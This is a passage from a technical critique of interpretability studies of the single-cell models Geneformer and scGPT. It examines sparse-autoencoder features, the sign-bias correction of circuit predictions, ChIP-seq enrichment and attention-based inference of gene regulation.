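1. Run 20 cells with the same knockdown through Geneformer, and encode layer 11 with its SAE.
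2. Find the features whose activation differs significantly from that at 100,000 gene positions in control cells.
3. If the knocked-down gene is a transcription factor, test whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than expected by chance.

Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, and the average knockdown changed 2.5 of about 4,600 features. Kendiukhov concludes that the model detects knockdowns. This is plausible, but the atlas doesn't report the same comparison for 20 control cells. Positions within one cell are not independent, so 20 control cells that happened to differ from the rest might also show changes in one or two features.

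Only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) changed features that matched their known targets, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. Those three may be chance matches, because if each factor had a 5% chance of passing, 2.4 would pass on average. The atlas doesn't give the threshold for this step, so this estimate is approximate.

With the multi-tissue SAE, five of 48 factors passed at layer 11, none at layer 0, four at layer 5 and one at layer 17. That makes 10 passes in 192 tests, compared with 9.6 expected at a 5% rate. None of the three factors that passed with the K562 SAE were among the five that passed at layer 11.

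Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, because SAEs trained on more varied cells hardly helped. The results fit that conclusion, but a weak test could also explain them. With 2.5 features per knockdown and 20 top genes per feature, the test looks for a factor's targets among only about 50 genes.

### Switching off labelled features

The labels do better in the experiment described earlier, in which switching off a Geneformer feature typically changed the predictions for its term's genes 2.36 times as much as those for other genes. This factor varied widely between features, and a few extreme values raised the mean to 8.98. A feature can have a high factor but a small effect. The feature with the highest factor, 114.5, changed the output for its term's genes by only −0.208, while one labelled "Mitotic Spindle Microtubules" changed it by −2.799 with a factor of 7.6. Switching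 off another feature with the same label raised the output by 0.672. The label therefore indicates which genes a feature affects, but not whether the feature makes the model more or less likely to predict them.

The scGPT version of the experiment gave a median factor of 0.98, but this is weak evidence either way because Kendiukhov ran it with placeholder expression values. Even a high factor in both models would not show that they had learned regulation. A model can predict hidden genes from co-expression alone, and a feature that helps it do so will mainly affect genes whose expression rises and falls together.

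### The signs of edges

The circuit study tests regulation more directly. Kendiukhov turns edges between features into predictions about genes by pairing each of the source feature's 15 top genes with each of the target's. If switching off the source feature weakens the target, Kendiukhov predicts that knocking down the source gene in each pair will lower the expression of the target gene.

In the preprint, Kendiukhov reported that 56.4% of 282,250 such predictions for K562 cells had the right sign, and described this as marginally above the 50% expected by chance. But 50% is the wrong chance level, because most of the predictions and most of the measured changes are negative. Let $p$ be the share of predictions that are negative and $q$ the share of measured changes that are negative. If the two are unrelated, their signs agree with probability

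$$A_0 = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2p-1)(2q-1)}{2} .$$

This equals 50% only if $p$ or $q$ is exactly one half. In the journal version, about 85% of predictions are negative, as are 53% to 59% of the measured changes, depending on the cells. The formula then gives 52.1% to 56.3%. Kendiukhov calls this correction for sign bias a routine check that interpretability studies should adopt, and applies it to three screens:

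| Cells | Gene pairs | Signs that agree | Expected from sign bias | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% | 0.03 points |
| RPE1 | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% | 0.35 points |
| Primary T cells | 1,557 | 50.35% | 50.68% | −0.33 points |

The first excess comes from unrounded values. The article gives the last excess as −0.03, which doesn't match its percentages. The preprint gave 56.4% for K562, but the published figure is 52.08%. The 56.40% in the table is for RPE1, the retinal cell line.

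Always predicting a fall, without using the model, would be right about 53% of the time in K562 and 59% in RPE1, more often than the circuits in both cell lines.

The excess of 0.35 points in RPE1 may not be real either. It would be about six standard errors from zero if all the pairs were independent, but they come from only 339 source genes. If the excess varies between source genes with a standard deviation of five points, the standard error is $5/\sqrt{339} \approx 0.27$ points, and an excess of 0.35 could easily be due to chance. The effect sizes also don't match, with correlations of −0.005 in K562 and 0.007 in RPE1.

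The preprint also tested whether each source gene's predicted targets were more likely than other genes to respond to its knockdown. Of the 599 source genes, 36 passed an uncorrected 5% threshold, and about 30 would pass by chance.

The T-cell test adds little. It uses 20 immune genes that experimenters disabled in T cells from human donors, but only one of the 20 is among the top genes of the layer-0 sources traced in K562. The experimenters also cut the genes, which disables the protein but leaves the RNA count almost unchanged, whereas a typical CRISPRi knockdown in the K562 data reduces the gene's own RNA to about a third. With 1,557 pairs, the standard error is at least 1.3 points, so the test could not have detected an excess as small as the one in RPE1. Kendiukhov reports a null result and says that a proper test needs source features chosen for T cells.

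### Where transcription factors bind

A transcription factor usually controls a gene by binding to DNA near it. ChIP-seq experiments locate these binding sites. Kendiukhov used ChIP-seq data from the ENCODE project, covering 184 factors in five cell lines, including K562, to check whether the circuits pair factors with genes they bind.

Predicted pairs in the main Geneformer experiment were 2.06 times as likely to have binding evidence as pairs in general. In the other three experiments, the ratio was at least 1.41. When Kendiukhov checked predictions against TRRUST instead, the ratio was only 1.12.

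The ratio of 2.06 is harder to interpret than it looks because binding is common in these data. Of the roughly four million possible factor-gene pairs, 37.5% count as bound. A ratio of 2.06 therefore means that about 77% of the predicted pairs are bound, and the highest possible ratio is 2.7. Many of the binding events in the data probably have little effect on the gene, since a typical factor is very unlikely to control more than a third of all genes.

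Gene activity could also produce much of the enrichment. Transcription factors bind mostly near active genes, where the DNA is more accessible. Geneformer's input contains only detected genes, while the background of 22,076 genes includes silent ones. If half the genes were active, and a factor bound 65% of those and 10% of the silent ones, the overall rate would be 37.5%, as in the real data. Randomly chosen active genes would then have an enrichment ratio of 1.7. A better comparison would keep the predicted factors and targets but pair them at random.

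Kendiukhov also repeated the sign test for pairs with binding evidence in K562. Their excess over the sign-bias level was 0.89 points in K562 and 1.03 in RPE1, compared with 0.03 and 0.35 for the remaining pairs. Kendiukhov concludes from this that the models capture a weak but detectable signal of direct regulation.

The evidence for that signal is weak because both excesses are less than two standard errors from zero. There are only 3,545 bound pairs in K562 and 5,009 in RPE1, so the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if every pair is independent. An average source gene in K562 has about 2,430 pairs, so the bound pairs could come from a few transcription factors, which would make the uncertainty much larger.

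In the abstract, the excess for bound pairs is 10 to 30 times that for other pairs, but in the results the ratio is about 30 in K562 and 3 in RPE1. The larger ratio comes from dividing by 0.03, which can't be distinguished from zero. Among bound pairs, stronger edges went with slightly smaller responses to knockdown, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.17. Kendiukhov suggests this is because cells buffer their most important genes against disturbance. That may be true, but a model that had learned the strength of regulation should show the opposite pattern.

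### Co-expression and the strength of edges

If the edges don't track regulation, they may only reflect correlations between genes. In the regression described earlier, co-expression in K562 cells had a correlation of only 0.098 with the edges' effect sizes, so it explained less than 1% of their variance. An edge's strength therefore can't be predicted from K562 correlations alone, but co-expression could still be the source of the edges. Geneformer's training cells came from many tissues, and genes that vary together across tissues may hardly vary within a single leukaemia line such as K562. Single-cell counts are also noisy, which lowers measured correlations.

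Testing only the pairs that became edges, roughly 1% of possible pairs, weakens the correlation further, because a relationship looks weaker when a sample includes only the top of the range. If co-expression and effect size were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 across all pairs, the correlation within the top 1% by effect size would be about 0.10, very close to what Kendiukhov found. Real effect sizes are not normally distributed, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a result under 1% is compatible with a noticeably stronger relationship overall.

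The regression can't show why edges share ontology terms, but Kendiukhov could use the same co-expression scores to compare edges that share a term with edges that don't. If the edges that share a term had much higher co-expression, that would support co-expression as an explanation for the shared-ontology fraction, regardless of how co-expression relates to edge strength.

### Attention weights and attribution

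Other ways of inferring regulation from these models have had similar problems. As reported earlier, Geneformer's attention weights predicted which K562 genes respond to a knockdown no better than correlations did, and worse than a gene's variance did. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* also tests whether adding attention improves predictions based on such simple measures. Together, mean expression, variance and the share of cells in which a gene is undetected scored 0.895, where 0.5 is chance. Adding attention changed the score by −0.0004.

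This null result is more convincing than most because Kendiukhov also tested the method on simulated cells with known regulatory links. Adding information about pairs of genes raised the score there by 0.45 to 0.52, so the method can detect such information when it is present. However, the simulation removed differences in variance between genes, which made the task easier than in real cells.

Attention is better at identifying known targets than at predicting responses. For nine transcription factors with at least four known targets in the data, Geneformer's layer-13 attention scored an average of 0.654, and all nine were above chance. But in a separate analysis in K562, correcting for measures of gene expression removed about three-quarters of attention's ability to identify TRRUST pairs. In RPE1 cells, the average for 54 factors was only 0.559. The attention weights may contain some regulatory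 information, but it is weak and confounded with gene expression.

Nobody knows the full set of regulatory links in real cells, so Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated a network of 128 genes in which every link is known. They trained a new scGPT on the simulated cells, attached a second network that predicts responses to perturbations, and used attribution to trace each prediction back to the inputs that contributed to it.

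The simulation also shows why a knockdown response differs from a list of direct targets. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of the cell, $A$ the matrix of regulatory links, $\mathbf{b}$ a baseline and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ the perturbation, the average state stops changing when

$$A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma} = 0 .$$

The perturbation therefore shifts the final state by $-A^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$, while its direct effects are $A\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. For example, if gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3, knocking down gene 1 lowers gene 3's expression even though the two genes have no direct link.

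Attribution to the input genes recovered some direct links between genes. It matched more links in the original network than in any of 999 rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. It did not recover total effects or whether a link was activating or inhibiting. Measured differences between perturbed and control cells recovered links much better than anything taken from the model.

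Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated a realistic study, in which a researcher knows the links for only the six genes that respond most to each perturbation. All the attribution scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets, but none significantly beat the rewired networks. The scores had picked out genes that respond strongly rather than genes that the perturbed gene directly regulates. A study that used only random targets as its null would have wrongly reported success. The ChIP-seq enrichment could be misleading in the same way, because it has no null that preserves how many genes each factor binds.

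### Noise and missing targets

These checks may be a poor standard for judging the models. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that most of the information in gene expression stays the same after a perturbation and the specific effects are sparse. Kendiukhov acknowledges that TRRUST lists only a fraction of true regulatory relationships, so a feature could match a transcription factor's real targets and still fail the test. A real regulatory link may also produce little response if the cell compensates for the knockdown.

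This reply is partly valid for the sign test, which counts every gene pair, including those where the knockdown had no detectable effect. In the attention study, only 2.8% of K562 pairs showed a clear response. If the circuits predicted the right sign for 75% of those pairs and did no better than the 52% baseline for the rest, the overall excess would be only 0.6 points. The observed excess was 0.03 points, but with a standard error of perhaps 0.3 points, the test can barely rule out an ability that biologists would find useful. Restricting the test to pairs with a clear response would make it far more sensitive.

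Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of the attention study, because simple gene measures predicted responses in the same data very well. Errors in TRRUST don't seem to explain the results either. When Kendiukhov kept only the TRRUST entries with a known direction, which require direct experimental evidence, the average score per factor hardly changed (0.682 instead of 0.692). But this check can't correct for targets missing from the database. Even if noise explains a failed test, that test still provides no evidence that the models have learned regulation.

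None of these tests compares edges that share an ontology term with edges that don't, which would be the most direct way to check whether agreement with the databases predicts agreement with experiments. Kendiukhov could do this by calculating the excess over the sign-bias level separately for each group. The closest result is in the preprint, where gene pairs supported by both Geneformer and scGPT had the right sign 57.3% of the time, compared with 56.4% for all pairs. Kendiukhov didn't calculate a sign-bias level for either figure, so this small difference may come from a difference in the share of negative predictions.
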